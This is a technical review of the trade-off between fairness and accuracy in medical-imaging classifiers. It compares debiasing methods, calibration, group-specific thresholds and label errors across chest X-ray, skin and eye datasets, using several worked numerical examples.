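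Differences in the groups' make-up also explain part of the gaps. Yang and colleagues rebalanced the test set so that every combination of age and race was the same size and had the same share of sick patients. This reduced the age gap for enlarged hearts and the race gap for "no finding", but significant gaps remained.

They repeated the experiment on 6,800 eye photographs, this time to detect retinopathy (damage to the retina). ERM's false negative rates differed by 43 points between patients aged 60 to 80 and patients aged 18 to 40, but by only 3 points between women and men. Again, debiasing reduced the gaps with little loss of AUROC. This front is much less certain than the chest X-ray fronts. If they held out 15% of the images for testing, as they did with the X-rays, the test set had about 1,000 images, and only those with retinopathy count towards the false negative rate. If the younger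 group had 20 such images, the standard error of its false negative rate would be around 11 points. A gap of 43 points would still be detectable, but the test set would be too small to distinguish a remaining gap of 5 points from one of 15.

On 32,259 skin images, the gaps by age and sex were below 2 points before any debiasing, and most models, including ERM, were near the Pareto front. Debiasing could therefore improve little. The accuracy lost in closing a gap thus depends on the dataset and the attribute as well as the method.

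### What the axes left out

The same networks look worse on other measures. Yang and colleagues also calculated the expected calibration error (ECE). To do this, they sorted patients into bins by score, measured the gap between the average score and the observed frequency of the condition in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of patients. For example, if half of the patients score 0.2 and 30% of them have the condition, while the other half score 0.8 and 80% of them have it, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

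For "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in ECE between groups. The correlation between the fairness gap and this calibration gap was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race, and −0.45 for sex and race together. These correlations are strong evidence of a pattern, but they don't show whether closing 10 points of the fairness gap adds 1 point or 10 to the calibration gap.

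Fairer models also had lower average precision and lower F1 scores, both for "no finding" and for fluid around the lungs. Each patient with the label has a precision value, which is the share of patients scoring at least as high who also have the label. Average precision is the mean of these values, and it can fall while the AUROC stays the same. If two of ten patients have the label and they rank first and sixth, the AUROC is 0.75 and the average precision is 0.67. If they rank third and fourth, the AUROC is still 0.75, but the average precision is 0.42. A front with AUROC on one axis can therefore hide mistakes among the highest scores, which matter most if a clinic acts on only the few highest-scoring patients.

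Lost information about prevalence probably explains some of this. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, 63% of the MIMIC-CXR images of patients aged 18 to 40 are labeled "no finding", compared with 23% for patients over 80. Age alone therefore helps predict the label, and a network that can't use it has less information to work with.

### Why equal error rates and calibration conflict

A little algebra shows why the conflict arises whenever prevalence differs and the model is imperfect. Let π_g be the share of group g with the label. In the version of equalised odds that compares average scores, patients with the label average μ₁ in every group, and patients without it average μ₀. The average score in group g is then

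π_g · μ₁ + (1 − π_g) · μ₀.

If the model is calibrated in group g, this average must equal π_g. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

π_g / (1 − π_g) = μ₀ / (1 − μ₁).

The right-hand side is the same for every group, but the left-hand side, the odds of having the label, is 1.73 for the younger patients and 0.30 for the older ones. No single pair of averages satisfies both equations. The only exception is a perfect model, with μ₁ = 1 and μ₀ = 0, for which the right-hand side is undefined.

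Two invented models with equalised odds show what happens to the "no finding" scores:

| μ₁ and μ₀ | Average score, ages 18–40 (true share 63%) | Average score, over 80 (true share 23%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 55% | 39% |
| 0.60 and 0.30 | 49% | 37% |

Both models underestimate how often younger patients are healthy and overestimate how often older patients are. The overestimate is the dangerous error in triage. On average, the first model is off by 8 points for younger patients and 16 for older ones, and the second is off by about 14 for both. The second model could therefore have almost no ECE gap even though it errs badly in opposite directions for the two groups.

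The trade-off between fairness and calibration in Yang and colleagues' data is what theory would lead one to expect, but its size is an empirical result that doesn't follow from the algebra. Their fairness axis for "no finding" shows one error rate at one threshold. Equalizing that rate is a weaker requirement than equalizing average scores across groups, both among patients with the label and among those without it. A calibrated model can have equal false positive rates at a particular threshold if the scores happen to be distributed that way. A hospital could also keep calibrated scores and give each group its own threshold.

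Miscalibration also changes the true risk that a threshold corresponds to. Zhang and colleagues warn that debiasing for equalised odds typically shifts the effective threshold for at least one group, so decisions may no longer match clinical guidelines. If a guideline recommends treatment above a 20% risk and one group's scores are 10 percentage points too low, patients in that group will go untreated until their true risk exceeds 30%.

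### A penalty sweep that made every group worse

Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods with ERM on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. They predicted "no finding", collapsed lung and fracture, and grouped patients by ethnicity, sex and age. Four of the methods aim at equalised odds: an adversary, MeanMatch, MMDMatch and FairALM. Three aim to help those on whom the model performs worst: GroupDRO and two methods that ignore groups and give more weight to patients the model gets wrong. The last two are simple baselines: Balanced ERM, which balances the group sizes, and training a separate model for every group. For each setting, they trained five networks on different parts of the data and computed intervals that account for variation from both the choice of network and the sample of test images.

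No method did significantly better than Balanced ERM on any measure for the worst-off group. The two methods that ignore groups seemed to do worse and were less well calibrated. Balanced ERM sometimes beat ERM, especially on AUROC.

Zhang and colleagues tested three fairness penalties (the adversary, MeanMatch and MMDMatch) by increasing the penalty weight λ step by step up to 100 and plotting each ethnic group's results for "no finding". At large λ, all three methods achieved equalised odds, and the gaps between groups in sensitivity, specificity and average score fell to zero. But AUROC dropped sharply and calibration error rose in every group. No increase in λ made the model better for any group, and any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity.

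Part of the damage to calibration was unavoidable because the share of images labeled "no finding" varies between 35% and 50% across ethnic groups. This didn't have to lower AUROC, since a model's risk estimates can be wrong while its ranking of patients stays the same. But AUROC fell in every group, so the networks became worse at telling patients with and without disease apart.

### Levelling down

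Suppose a model misses 30% of sick women and 18% of sick men. Three possible replacements miss 18% of both, 30% of both and 35% of both, so each has a gap of zero between the sexes. The first helps women without harming men. The second harms men without helping women, which is known as levelling down. The third harms both groups, a pattern Zhang and colleagues found at high penalties. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge this danger, noting that enforcing equalised odds often reduces overall performance.

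The argument against accepting such a loss is that it helps no patient. A woman whose cancer the software misses gains nothing when it also misses a man's. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* that enforcing equality between groups can violate the duties to do good and avoid harm if it makes care worse for some patients. Zhang and colleagues add a practical reason to start by minimising error for the worst-off group. A developer with such a model can still equalise results by degrading those of the other groups, but it is much harder to start with an equal model and reach the lowest possible error for the worst-off group. Some gaps may also have a clinical cause that equalising the results would not remove, such as the other illnesses that make older patients' X-rays harder to read.

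One argument for accepting some loss of accuracy is the egalitarian view that unequal reliability is unfair in itself, and that this matters even when removing it helps nobody directly. This argument supports a small loss at most, unless one thinks that equality outweighs missed illness.

The argument is stronger when patients compete for the same resource. If a hospital can give only 20 patients an urgent scan, lowering one group's scores moves patients from the other group up the queue, so an apparent levelling down in a table of error rates may be redistribution. The measured loss of accuracy may also be overstated if the labels are wrong. A model that has learned the labelling software's mistakes will score well on test labels with the same mistakes, and correcting it will look like a loss of accuracy. Finally, a clue that works in one hospital may fail in another, so a model that stops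 using it might do better elsewhere. Yang and colleagues' tests on external data give this some support.

None of these arguments justifies the far end of Zhang and colleagues' sweep for an ordinary diagnostic tool. Such a tool doesn't reorder a queue, so a lower AUROC in every group means more missed illnesses, more false alarms or both for patients in each group, on average across thresholds. To defend that outcome, a developer would need evidence that the labels were misleading or that the model would do better where the hospital plans to use it.

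### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both teams trained DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR, so the data and the architecture explain little of the disagreement. They differed mainly in what they measured and which models they showed.

| | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | Enlarged heart, by age | "No finding", by ethnicity |
| Fairness measure | One error rate | Both error rates and average scores |
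| Performance measure | Overall AUROC, with worst-group AUROC as a check | AUROC, loss and calibration in each group |
| Models shown | All settings, with the front marked | Results at each penalty strength |
| Starting point | ERM | Balanced ERM |

The choice of fairness measure probably affects the cost of debiasing most. Closing one gap between groups can be easy when closing two is not, as a hypothetical model shows. Its raw scores average 0 for healthy patients in both groups. For sick patients, they average 1.66 in group A and 1.19 in group B, so the disease is harder to detect in group B. The standard deviation is 1 for both healthy and sick patients in each group, and the classification threshold is 1.

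| Model | AUROC, A and B | Missed, A and B | False alarms, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 and 0.80 | 25% and 42% | 16% and 16% |
| Group B's scores raised by 0.47 | 0.88 and 0.80 | 25% and 25% | 16% and 30% |
| Group A's scores blurred to match B's | 0.80 and 0.80 | 42% and 42% | 16% and 16% |

Raising group B's scores closes the gap in missed illness and leaves the AUROC within each group unchanged, but it nearly doubles group B's false-alarm rate. A plot of worst-group AUROC against the FNR gap doesn't show that increase. A method that must also equalise false alarms has to make the model worse for group A, as in the last row, unless it can separate sick from healthy patients better in group B. Yang and colleagues' success with the FNR gap resembles the second row. Zhang and colleagues saw sensitivity rise only as specificity fell, and at large λ their models lost more performance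 than the last row suggests, because AUROC fell in every group.

The task also matters. In both papers, fairer models had worse calibration for "no finding". Yang and colleagues' most favourable example was detecting enlarged hearts, with fairness measured across age groups, and Zhang and colleagues' benchmark didn't include that task.

Penalty strength and model selection also contribute to the difference between the two papers' findings. Zhang and colleagues' sweep increases the penalty until the gaps reach zero, and they report the settings with the worst trade-offs along with the milder ones. A Pareto front would exclude a setting that ruins the AUROC unless it had the smallest gap in the collection. Their main comparison has the opposite problem, because it kept only weakly penalised models, which hardly closed the gaps. The same networks could therefore support the claim that debiasing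 barely reduces performance, does nothing or harms everyone, depending on which of them a paper shows.

The two teams also judged GroupDRO by different standards. Yang and colleagues credit it with closing a gap, while Zhang and colleagues found that it didn't significantly improve results for the worst-off group. Both findings can be true if the gap closed because scores shifted or because results got worse for the better-served group.

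Pooling the groups in the overall AUROC seems to be a smaller part of the explanation, because Yang and colleagues got similar fronts with worst-group AUROC. A table of both error rates and the calibration error for each age group, for every model on their front, would show whether GroupDRO and DANN detected disease that ERM missed or only shifted the scores.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most favourable recent evidence is in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, which compares 960 models for skin lesions (with women and men as the groups) and glaucoma (with three racial groups). Each network's score is a sum of contributions from many internal features, so the difference in average score between two groups is the sum of the differences for each feature. If one feature adds 0.3 to women's scores and another subtracts 0.3, the total difference is zero although the network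 treats the groups differently. The paper adds a penalty that applies to each feature's difference separately, so that opposite differences can't cancel.

The fronts plot balanced accuracy and the equalised odds difference. Higher hypervolumes are better:

| Training | Skin lesions | Glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.225 | 0.239 |
| Penalty on scores only (three versions) | 0.234 to 0.250 | 0.247 to 0.253 |
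| Penalties on scores and features (three versions) | 0.254 to 0.262 | 0.255 to 0.259 |

Every kind of fairness penalty beat ERM. The researchers also looked for models that had small gaps and a balanced accuracy at most 0.01 below the best ERM result. With both penalties, they found equalised odds differences of about 4 points for skin lesions, with an AUROC of about 0.91, and 6 to 7 points for glaucoma, with an AUROC of about 0.85.

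These results count against the idea that equalised odds always requires a large loss, but they overstate the advantage over ERM. The total of 960 models works out only if ERM had one setting, each single penalty had five and each pair of penalties had 25. ERM's front was therefore a single point, compared with the best of up to 25. The hypervolumes also use a fixed threshold of 0.5, which may suit some methods better than others. For the low-gap models, the researchers picked both the setting and the threshold on the test data, so the reported gaps are probably too small. They don't report calibration, the measure on which the fairer chest X-ray models did worse.

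*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* studies software that cleans up noisy scans before a diagnostic model reads them. The researchers added simulated noise to CheXpert images, restored them with three kinds of network and passed the results to a classifier for 12 findings. They then retrained the restoration networks with a fairness loss while keeping the classifier frozen. For one of these networks, they also tried different fairness weights. Raising the weight barely changed the AUROC, and the fairness measures fluctuated without improving much.

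It would be a mistake to read this as a flat front on which fairness costs nothing. The loss was

L = L_restoration + λ · (L_diagnosis + EOD²),

where EOD is the largest equalised odds difference across age, sex and race. (The part in brackets is a moving average over batches.) Since λ multiplies both the diagnostic loss and the fairness term, a larger λ gives both of them more weight relative to image quality. It doesn't shift the balance from accuracy to fairness, as λ does in Zhang and colleagues' sweep. The fairness term is also small. The average difference between age groups was 0.17 on the original images, and its square is about 0.03.

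Most of the unfairness was in the classifier, which the training could not change. Restoration raised the equalised odds difference between the sexes by a median of 24% from a starting value of only 0.05, or about 1 percentage point. With the fairness loss, the increase was 8%. The researchers recommend intervening in the classifier first. In their sweep, changing how the images were restored did little to reduce the classifier's bias, and the results provide almost no evidence about the cost of debiasing the classifier itself.

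Two other studies tested no debiasing method, but they are relevant to choosing a measure for the cost of debiasing. Dominique and colleagues audited the top three entries in a 2020 skin cancer competition, which had ranked teams by AUROC. The test set had 10,982 images, 261 of them melanomas. The winning model had an AUROC of 0.946 for women and 0.951 for men, and none of the three models had a significant AUROC difference between the sexes in either age band. All three would look fair on a plot that measured fairness by the AUROC gap between the sexes.

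However, Dominique and colleagues found that the winner overestimated some risks and underestimated others, with much stronger evidence of overestimation. To test this, they trained additional models to predict where the estimates would be wrong, using age, sex, lesion site, clinic and the network's own features, and then checked those predictions on other images. Apart from the predicted risk itself, age was the most important factor in predicting both kinds of error. The test used a tolerance of zero, so with enough data it would detect even a clinically trivial error. It therefore establishes that the errors exist and vary with age, but not that they are large enough to change anyone's treatment.

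*Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity*, a study of entries to a chest X-ray challenge, also found that differences between groups depended on the measure. The winner's agreement with the reference standard didn't differ significantly between groups, but its error rates did for some of them. The runner-up's error rates showed no significant differences, but its agreement differed for one group. The paper presents these results as a sign that high accuracy and fairness may be achievable together. That reading is optimistic, because each model showed a group difference on one of the measures, and a test can miss a real difference when groups are small.

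### How to state a cost

"Debiasing costs 0.01 of AUROC" leaves out who bears the loss and how far the gap closed. Here is an invented example with 1,000 younger patients, 50 of them sick, and 1,000 older patients, 250 of them sick:

| Model | Younger patients missed | Older patients missed | FNR gap | All missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20 (40%) | 50 (20%) | 20 points | 70 |
| Moderate penalty | 14 (28%) | 60 (24%) | 4 points | 74 |
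| Strong penalty | 18 (36%) | 90 (36%) | 0 points | 108 |

All three models are on the front if the axes are total missed cases and the gap. Moving from ERM to the moderate penalty finds 6 more sick younger patients and misses 10 more sick older ones. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is acceptable. The strong penalty closes the last 4 points of the gap but is worse for both groups than the moderate penalty, missing 4 more younger patients and 30 more older ones. A paper that reported only the two ends of this front would make debiasing look like a choice between a large gap and many more missed cases, even though the moderate penalty closes most of the gap.

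A usable description of the first step would be: "At the threshold the clinic intends to use, the moderate penalty narrows the FNR gap between the age groups from 20 points under ERM to 4. Per 1,000 patients in each group, the model misses 6 fewer younger patients and 10 more older patients than the ERM model does." It should also give the change in false alarms for each group, because the clinic might accept 10 more missed cases if 200 healthy patients avoided a biopsy, but refuse them if false alarms also rose.

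If clinicians will see the score itself, they also need to know how well it is calibrated in each group and whether any error is an overestimate or an underestimate. Readers also need to know which baseline was used. If the comparison had started from Balanced ERM, resampling might have accounted for part of the 16-point improvement, leaving a smaller gain from the penalty to weigh against the 10 additional missed cases.

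## Why ordinary training often sits near the front

The claim that ordinary training (ERM) sits near the Pareto front can mean that hardly any debiased model beats ERM on both axes (the weak version), or that hardly any has a much smaller gap at about the same AUROC (the strong version). Suppose an ERM model has an AUROC of 0.850 and a gap of 20 points, while a debiased model has an AUROC of 0.845 and a gap of 5 points. ERM is on the front because it has the highest AUROC, so the weak version holds. The strong version fails, because the debiased model's gap is 15 points smaller and its AUROC is only 0.005 lower.

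The chest X-ray fronts of Yang and colleagues resemble this example, with ERM at the high-AUROC end and gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. The large comparisons of methods mostly support the weak version but don't settle the strong one.

### Eleven algorithms on ten datasets

For the MEDFAIR benchmark, Zong and colleagues trained over 7,000 models with eleven algorithms. ERM was one. The other ten were:

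- resampling;
- a network with shared features and a separate classifier for each group;
- three adversarial methods;
- two "disentanglement" methods, which try to keep information about the group apart from information about the disease;
- GroupDRO, SWAD and sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

The ten datasets cover chest X-rays, skin and eye photographs, retinal scans, CT scans of the heart and lungs, and brain MRI. The smallest has 110 scans and the largest 370,955 images. Zong and colleagues looked at one patient attribute at a time (age, sex, race or skin type) and averaged three runs with different random seeds.

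To compare the algorithms across datasets, Zong and colleagues ranked all eleven for each combination of dataset and attribute and then averaged each algorithm's ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a Nemenyi test identifies which pairs of algorithms differ. The researchers did this for overall AUROC, worst-group AUROC and the AUROC gap, first on images from the same source as the training data and then on external data.

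No algorithm was significantly better than ERM on any of the three measures in either setting, although SWAD ranked first for overall and worst-group AUROC in both. Some methods that ranked above ERM on familiar data ranked below it on external data.

These results don't prove that the methods are equally good, because the test can detect only large differences in rank. Two algorithms differ significantly under the Nemenyi test only if their average ranks are at least

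q · √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

apart, where k is the number of algorithms, N the number of combinations, and q about 3.22 for eleven algorithms at the 5% level. The datasets and attributes in MEDFAIR make 20 combinations, which gives a minimum difference of about 3.4 ranks. A debiasing method that came third on average would not differ significantly from ERM if ERM came sixth. The external tests allow at most 10 combinations, so the minimum there is at least 4.8 ranks.

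Ranks also discard the size of a difference. A method that gains 0.05 of AUROC on one dataset and loses 0.001 on another gets one good rank and one bad rank. A rank from 110 brain scans, which is mostly luck, counts as much as a rank from 370,955 X-rays. And a method that works well against one cause of bias can get a mediocre average rank if most of the datasets have other causes. The design suits Zong and colleagues' question of whether any method is better for medical imaging in general, but a hospital with one dataset and one known gap has a different question. To show that a method is no better than ERM for that hospital, a researcher would have to name the smallest difference that matters, say 0.01 of AUROC, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

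The rank tests also measured fairness by AUROC alone, so they did not capture the improvement when a method closed a gap between groups in missed illness by shifting one group's scores.

### ERM trains for one of the axes

ERM often sits near the front partly because it optimises something close to AUROC. Its loss is low when sick patients get high probabilities and healthy patients get low ones, and a model that does this usually ranks sick patients above healthy ones, which is what AUROC measures. If ERM finds the network h\* with the lowest average loss, then L_task(h) ≥ L_task(h\*) for every other network h, so a method that minimises L_task + λ · L_fair can at best match ERM on L_task.

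Results from Kurian and colleagues fit this account. Besides the glaucoma images, they used 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR to predict three conditions at once. Ordinary training had the highest AUROC on both datasets. On the X-rays, the AUROC of the six debiasing methods was 0.007 to 0.022 lower.

But the inequality applies only to the training images. On new patients, a method can beat ERM by reducing memorisation, whether or not it improves fairness. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared a carefully tuned ERM with 13 other methods on seven image datasets, two of them medical. Nine of the 13 had a higher AUROC than ERM on Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, and four did on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images. So ERM doesn't reliably have the highest AUROC, and its training objective only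 partly explains why it often sits near the front.

### A good risk score contains most of the front

A more interesting explanation is that an accurate risk score already contains most of the possible trade-offs, and the developer only has to choose cut-offs. Let p be the true probability that a patient is sick, given the image and the group, and let D be 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 if not. The error rates in group g are then

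FNR_g = E[(1 − D) · p | g] / E[p | g] and FPR_g = E[D · (1 − p) | g] / E[1 − p | g],

where E is the average over patients in the group. The image affects both rates only through p. If two patients in the same group have the same p, nothing else in their images can help the model decide between them. For any number of flagged patients, flagging those with the highest p catches the most sick ones. A separate cut-off on p for each group is therefore all that an optimal decision rule needs, as long as the aim is to limit the difference in one error rate.

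No network estimates p exactly, but in 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved that a good approximation is enough. As Cruz and Hardt summarise the theorem, if a score is close to the best possible one in squared error, adjusting its cut-offs by group comes close to the best result that any model with equal error rates can achieve. Cruz and Hardt also mention counterexamples for other loss functions.

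Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the theory to partial fairness, where some gap remains, and to other ways of valuing decisions. In their analysis, the front's location depends on the population, the value of each outcome and the fairness measure, but not on how the model is trained. For some fairness measures, the optimal rule even favours people with a lower p. They also give an example of a debiasing method that applied different thresholds to different groups without access to group membership. A debiased image network might do the same, since it can often infer age or sex from the image.

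### What group-specific thresholds can and cannot do

Here is an invented model with four possible scores. Each group has 100 sick and 900 healthy patients.

| Score | Sick, group A | Sick, group B | Healthy, in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 20 | 225 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 540 |

The AUROC is 0.87 in group A, 0.78 in group B and 0.82 overall, with ties counted as half. Now compare four ways of turning these scores into decisions:

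| Decision rule | Missed, A and B | FNR gap | False alarms, A and B | FPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 0.5 for both groups | 20% and 40% | 20 points | 15% and 15% | 0 points | 83.5% |
| Group B's cut-off lowered to 0.3 | 20% and 20% | 0 points | 15% and 40% | 25 points | 73.3% |
| Group A's cut-off raised to 0.7 | 40% and 40% | 0 points | 5% and 15% | 10 points | 87.0% |
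| Both error rates equal | 40% and 40% | 0 points | 15% and 15% | 0 points | 82.5% |

Lowering group B's cut-off finds 20 more sick patients, which closes the gap in missed illness, but it also adds 225 false alarms in that group. The AUROC stays at 0.82 because it is calculated from the raw scores, which haven't changed.

Equalising both error rates again means giving group A one of group B's worse combinations of errors. For the combination in the last row, the hospital could split group A at random, applying the 0.5 cut-off to 69% of patients, flagging 5% and clearing 26% regardless of their scores. This would miss 20 more sick patients in group A without helping anyone in group B, so few clinicians would agree to it. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a difference of 5 points makes such random assignment unnecessary.

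A plot of AUROC against the FNR gap would put the last three rules at the same point, although one finds more disease and the other two miss more. Accuracy is also a poor guide because only a tenth of the patients are sick, so it favours closing the gap by raising group A's cut-off, which levels down detection. A plot that includes group-specific thresholds therefore needs an axis that weights missed illness and false alarms by their clinical importance.

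### Eleven thousand models on tabular data

Cruz and Hardt tested the theory by training 11,000 models on six datasets of census and healthcare survey data. For each task, they trained 20 kinds of model with 50 settings each. These combined four standard learners, such as gradient boosting and neural networks, with five fairness methods or with none.

Comparing an ordinary model with a debiased one is difficult because they usually differ in both accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt deal with this by "unprocessing" the debiased model, choosing new cut-offs for each group that maximise accuracy without regard to fairness. Suppose model A comes from ordinary training and has an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 15 points between groups, while model B is debiased and has 78% and 3 points. Neither dominates the other. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy to 80%, A evidently has the better risk scores,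 because it is still more accurate when neither model is constrained to be fair. If adjusting A's cut-offs to reduce its gap to 3 points then leaves its accuracy at 79%, A is more accurate than B at the same level of fairness.

On every dataset, Cruz and Hardt took the model with the highest accuracy before any adjustment and varied its cut-offs to reach different levels of fairness. The resulting front matched or dominated all the other models, within the 95% confidence intervals. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method paired with gradient boosting rather than ordinary training, so the fairness training had apparently produced slightly better risk scores.

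This is strong evidence for tabular data, but Cruz and Hardt did not test images. They suggest that gradient boosting on tables probably comes close to the true probabilities. An image network has to learn to estimate risk from thousands of pixels, sometimes with data from only a few hundred patients, and may be much further from p. The theorem guarantees little for such a network. Debiasing, like any other change that makes the network generalise better, could then help by improving the scores.

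### Thresholds on medical images

*OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2026) included something close to a test of group-specific thresholds. One of its baselines combined several networks and applied the 2016 procedure to the combined output. On images for glaucoma detection in Asian, Black and White patients, the share of sick patients this baseline caught differed by more than 11 points between groups. The gap was around 6 points for the ordinary, unadjusted ensemble, so the thresholds seem to have widened it.

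Small samples may be part of the problem. If a group's cut-off is based on 50 sick patients and the model misses 20% of them, the standard error of that miss rate is 5.7 percentage points, and the cut-off will often miss its target on new patients. For this reason, Rystrøm and colleagues consider the procedure unsuitable for small datasets. They also point out that it requires each patient's group at the time of the decision, and the image isn't labelled with it. Hospitals usually have age and sex on file, so this objection is weaker for those attributes than for skin type.

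OxonFair handles the missing label by training the network to predict the patient's group as well as the disease. The developer then combines the two outputs to satisfy a fairness constraint on validation data. In effect, each patient's threshold depends on their predicted group. In the glaucoma experiment, Rystrøm and colleagues report a fairness violation of only 0.011 for this method, so thresholds based on an inferred group can work on medical images.

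In Tan and colleagues' results on HAM10000, OxonFair probably achieved its high fairness scores by giving nearly everyone the same decision. On a scale where 100 means no difference between the age groups, it scored 99.3 for equalised odds, compared with 86.8 for ERM, at almost the same AUROC. It also scored 99.3 for demographic parity, meaning that it flagged nearly the same share of younger and older patients, which is suspicious if skin cancer is more common in older people. Suppose the prevalence differs by 10 points. A model with equal error rates in both groups would then flag (TPR − FPR) × 10 points more of the older patients, where TPR and FPR are the shares of sick and healthy patients it flags. If it flags only 0.7 points more, TPR and FPR are about 7 points apart, whereas scores with an AUROC of 0.88 should allow a separation of around 60. Only 14% of the lesions are malignant,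 so a model that called all of them benign would be 86% accurate and score 100 on both fairness measures.

The evidence from images is therefore limited and mixed. A proper test would repeat Cruz and Hardt's procedure on image networks and measure performance by weighting each kind of error instead of using accuracy.

### Wrong labels hold every method back

All the methods learn from the same labels, including the wrong ones. A radiologist audited 1,200 reports for Zhang and colleagues, about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group, and found that the automatic "no finding" label was right only 64.1% of the time. The label was least reliable for patients over 80 and most reliable for those aged 18 to 40. Its reliability did not differ significantly between sexes or ethnic groups.

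Label errors on this scale can make a good model look unfair. If 25% of the "no finding" labels are wrong for younger patients and 45% are wrong for older patients, the test will count those same shares of a perfect model's predictions on these images as mistakes. The model will appear to have a 20-point gap between the groups, which a debiasing method could close only by introducing real mistakes. Faulty test labels also favour methods that reproduce the training labels as given, as ERM does.

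The audit covered only reports labelled "no finding", so it doesn't show how often the software wrongly recorded a disease. The usual measure of underdiagnosis for this task depends on images without that label. The radiologist also saw only the text of the reports. Older patients' additional illnesses make their reports harder for both people and software to classify.

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the labels by comparing ERM's scores with hospital records. At the same predicted probability of "no finding", the chance of a long hospital stay differed between age groups. They couldn't tell whether the difference came from biased labels or from ordinary differences in how hospitals care for older patients.

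Faulty labels could explain why debiasing struggles with "no finding" across age groups. They are a poor explanation for differences between ethnic groups, because the audit found no significant difference in label quality between them. They also can't fully explain the age differences, since GroupDRO and adversarial debiasing closed a 20-point gap between age groups for enlarged hearts in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

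### Small gaps and well-tuned baselines

Sometimes ERM is near the front because there is little unfairness to fix. *FairMedFM* benchmarks 20 foundation models, large networks pretrained on broad collections of images, across 17 medical datasets. One experiment adapted such models to chest X-rays, skin lesions and glaucoma, then added debiasing. It adapted them either by linear probing, which trains only a final layer on fixed features, or by LoRA, which also adjusts the network through small added matrices. The table gives averages over the three datasets, with women and men as the groups.

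| Adaptation | Debiasing | Overall AUROC | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | none | 0.761 | 0.005 |
| Linear probing | GroupDRO | 0.757 | 0.005 |
| Linear probing | resampling | 0.757 | 0.006 |
| Linear probing | adversary | 0.758 | 0.005 |
| LoRA | none | 0.825 | 0.020 |
| LoRA | GroupDRO | 0.795 | 0.012 |
| LoRA | resampling | 0.833 | 0.019 |
| LoRA | adversary | 0.805 | 0.006 |

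With linear probing, the AUROC gap was only 0.005 before debiasing, so no method could have achieved much. LoRA left a larger gap to reduce. Adding the adversary cut it by more than two thirds but lowered AUROC by 0.020. Resampling dominates ordinary LoRA training, with a higher AUROC and a smaller gap, but the gap shrank by only 0.001, and the difference in calibration error between women and men rose from 0.35 to 1.01 points. The paper's conclusion that existing methods are "not always effective" seems right. Switching from linear probing to LoRA changed AUROC far more than any debiasing method did.

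A strong baseline also makes debiasing look less useful. Tan and colleagues used over 10,000 GPU hours to search for good settings for every method, including ERM. The choice of optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), its learning rate and the pretrained starting weights clearly affected both accuracy and fairness, while network depth, batch size and weight decay mattered less. The best optimiser differed between datasets.

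They conclude that most debiasing methods do not reliably beat a well-tuned ERM. To count as "fairness without harm", a method had to improve results for both groups relative to ERM. Only RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images, did so on all seven datasets in both validation and testing. DFR, a debiasing method, did so on all seven in validation but only two in testing.

The most reliable competitor to ERM in this benchmark was ERM with RandAugment. RandAugment does not take group membership into account, so this combination is still ordinary training by the definition used here, but with better training data.

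The two medical datasets are less favourable to ordinary training than the overall conclusion suggests:

| Method | HAM10000: AUROC, worst group, gap | Fitzpatrick17k: AUROC, worst group, gap |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.884, 0.847, 0.041 | 0.897, 0.884, 0.029 |
| RandAugment | 0.891, 0.847, 0.050 | 0.913, 0.902, 0.025 |
| Bias Mimicking | 0.895, 0.865, 0.030 | 0.910, 0.899, 0.023 |
| FSCL | 0.894, 0.859, 0.037 | 0.907, 0.898, 0.022 |
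| GroupDRO | 0.877, 0.840, 0.050 | 0.907, 0.901, 0.019 |

The groups are younger and older patients in HAM10000, and lighter and darker skin in Fitzpatrick17k. Bias Mimicking changes how often the network trains on each kind of image, and FSCL makes the features of patients with the same diagnosis more similar across groups. Both beat ordinary training (ERM) on all three measures in both datasets. RandAugment widened the gap on HAM10000 because the gain went to the better-served group.

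The two methods reduced the gap by at most about 0.01, and with 13 methods compared, a couple would probably look good on two datasets by luck. Both methods also had slightly worse equalised odds than ERM on HAM10000. Still, anyone working with skin images has more reason to try them than the average over seven mostly non-medical datasets suggests.

### Methods reported to beat ERM

Three recent methods have larger reported advantages. The biggest is for FairDi, from Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Distillation*. Training has three stages:

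1. Train a network on all patients, with more weight on difficult images and on groups whose losses differ from the rest.
2. Freeze its features and train one "teacher" for each group, which is just a new final layer tuned to that group.
3. Train a single "student" layer to imitate the appropriate teacher for each patient.

Masroor and colleagues tested FairDi on five of the MEDFAIR datasets, with eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. On average, FairDi reached an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.849 for ERM. Its worst-group AUROC was 0.905 against 0.808, and its AUROC gap was 0.017 against 0.059. In the same kind of rank test that MEDFAIR used, FairDi's worst-group AUROC was significantly better than that of all four competitors (ERM, GroupDRO, SWAD and an earlier fairness method). These results are direct evidence against a general claim that nothing beats ERM.

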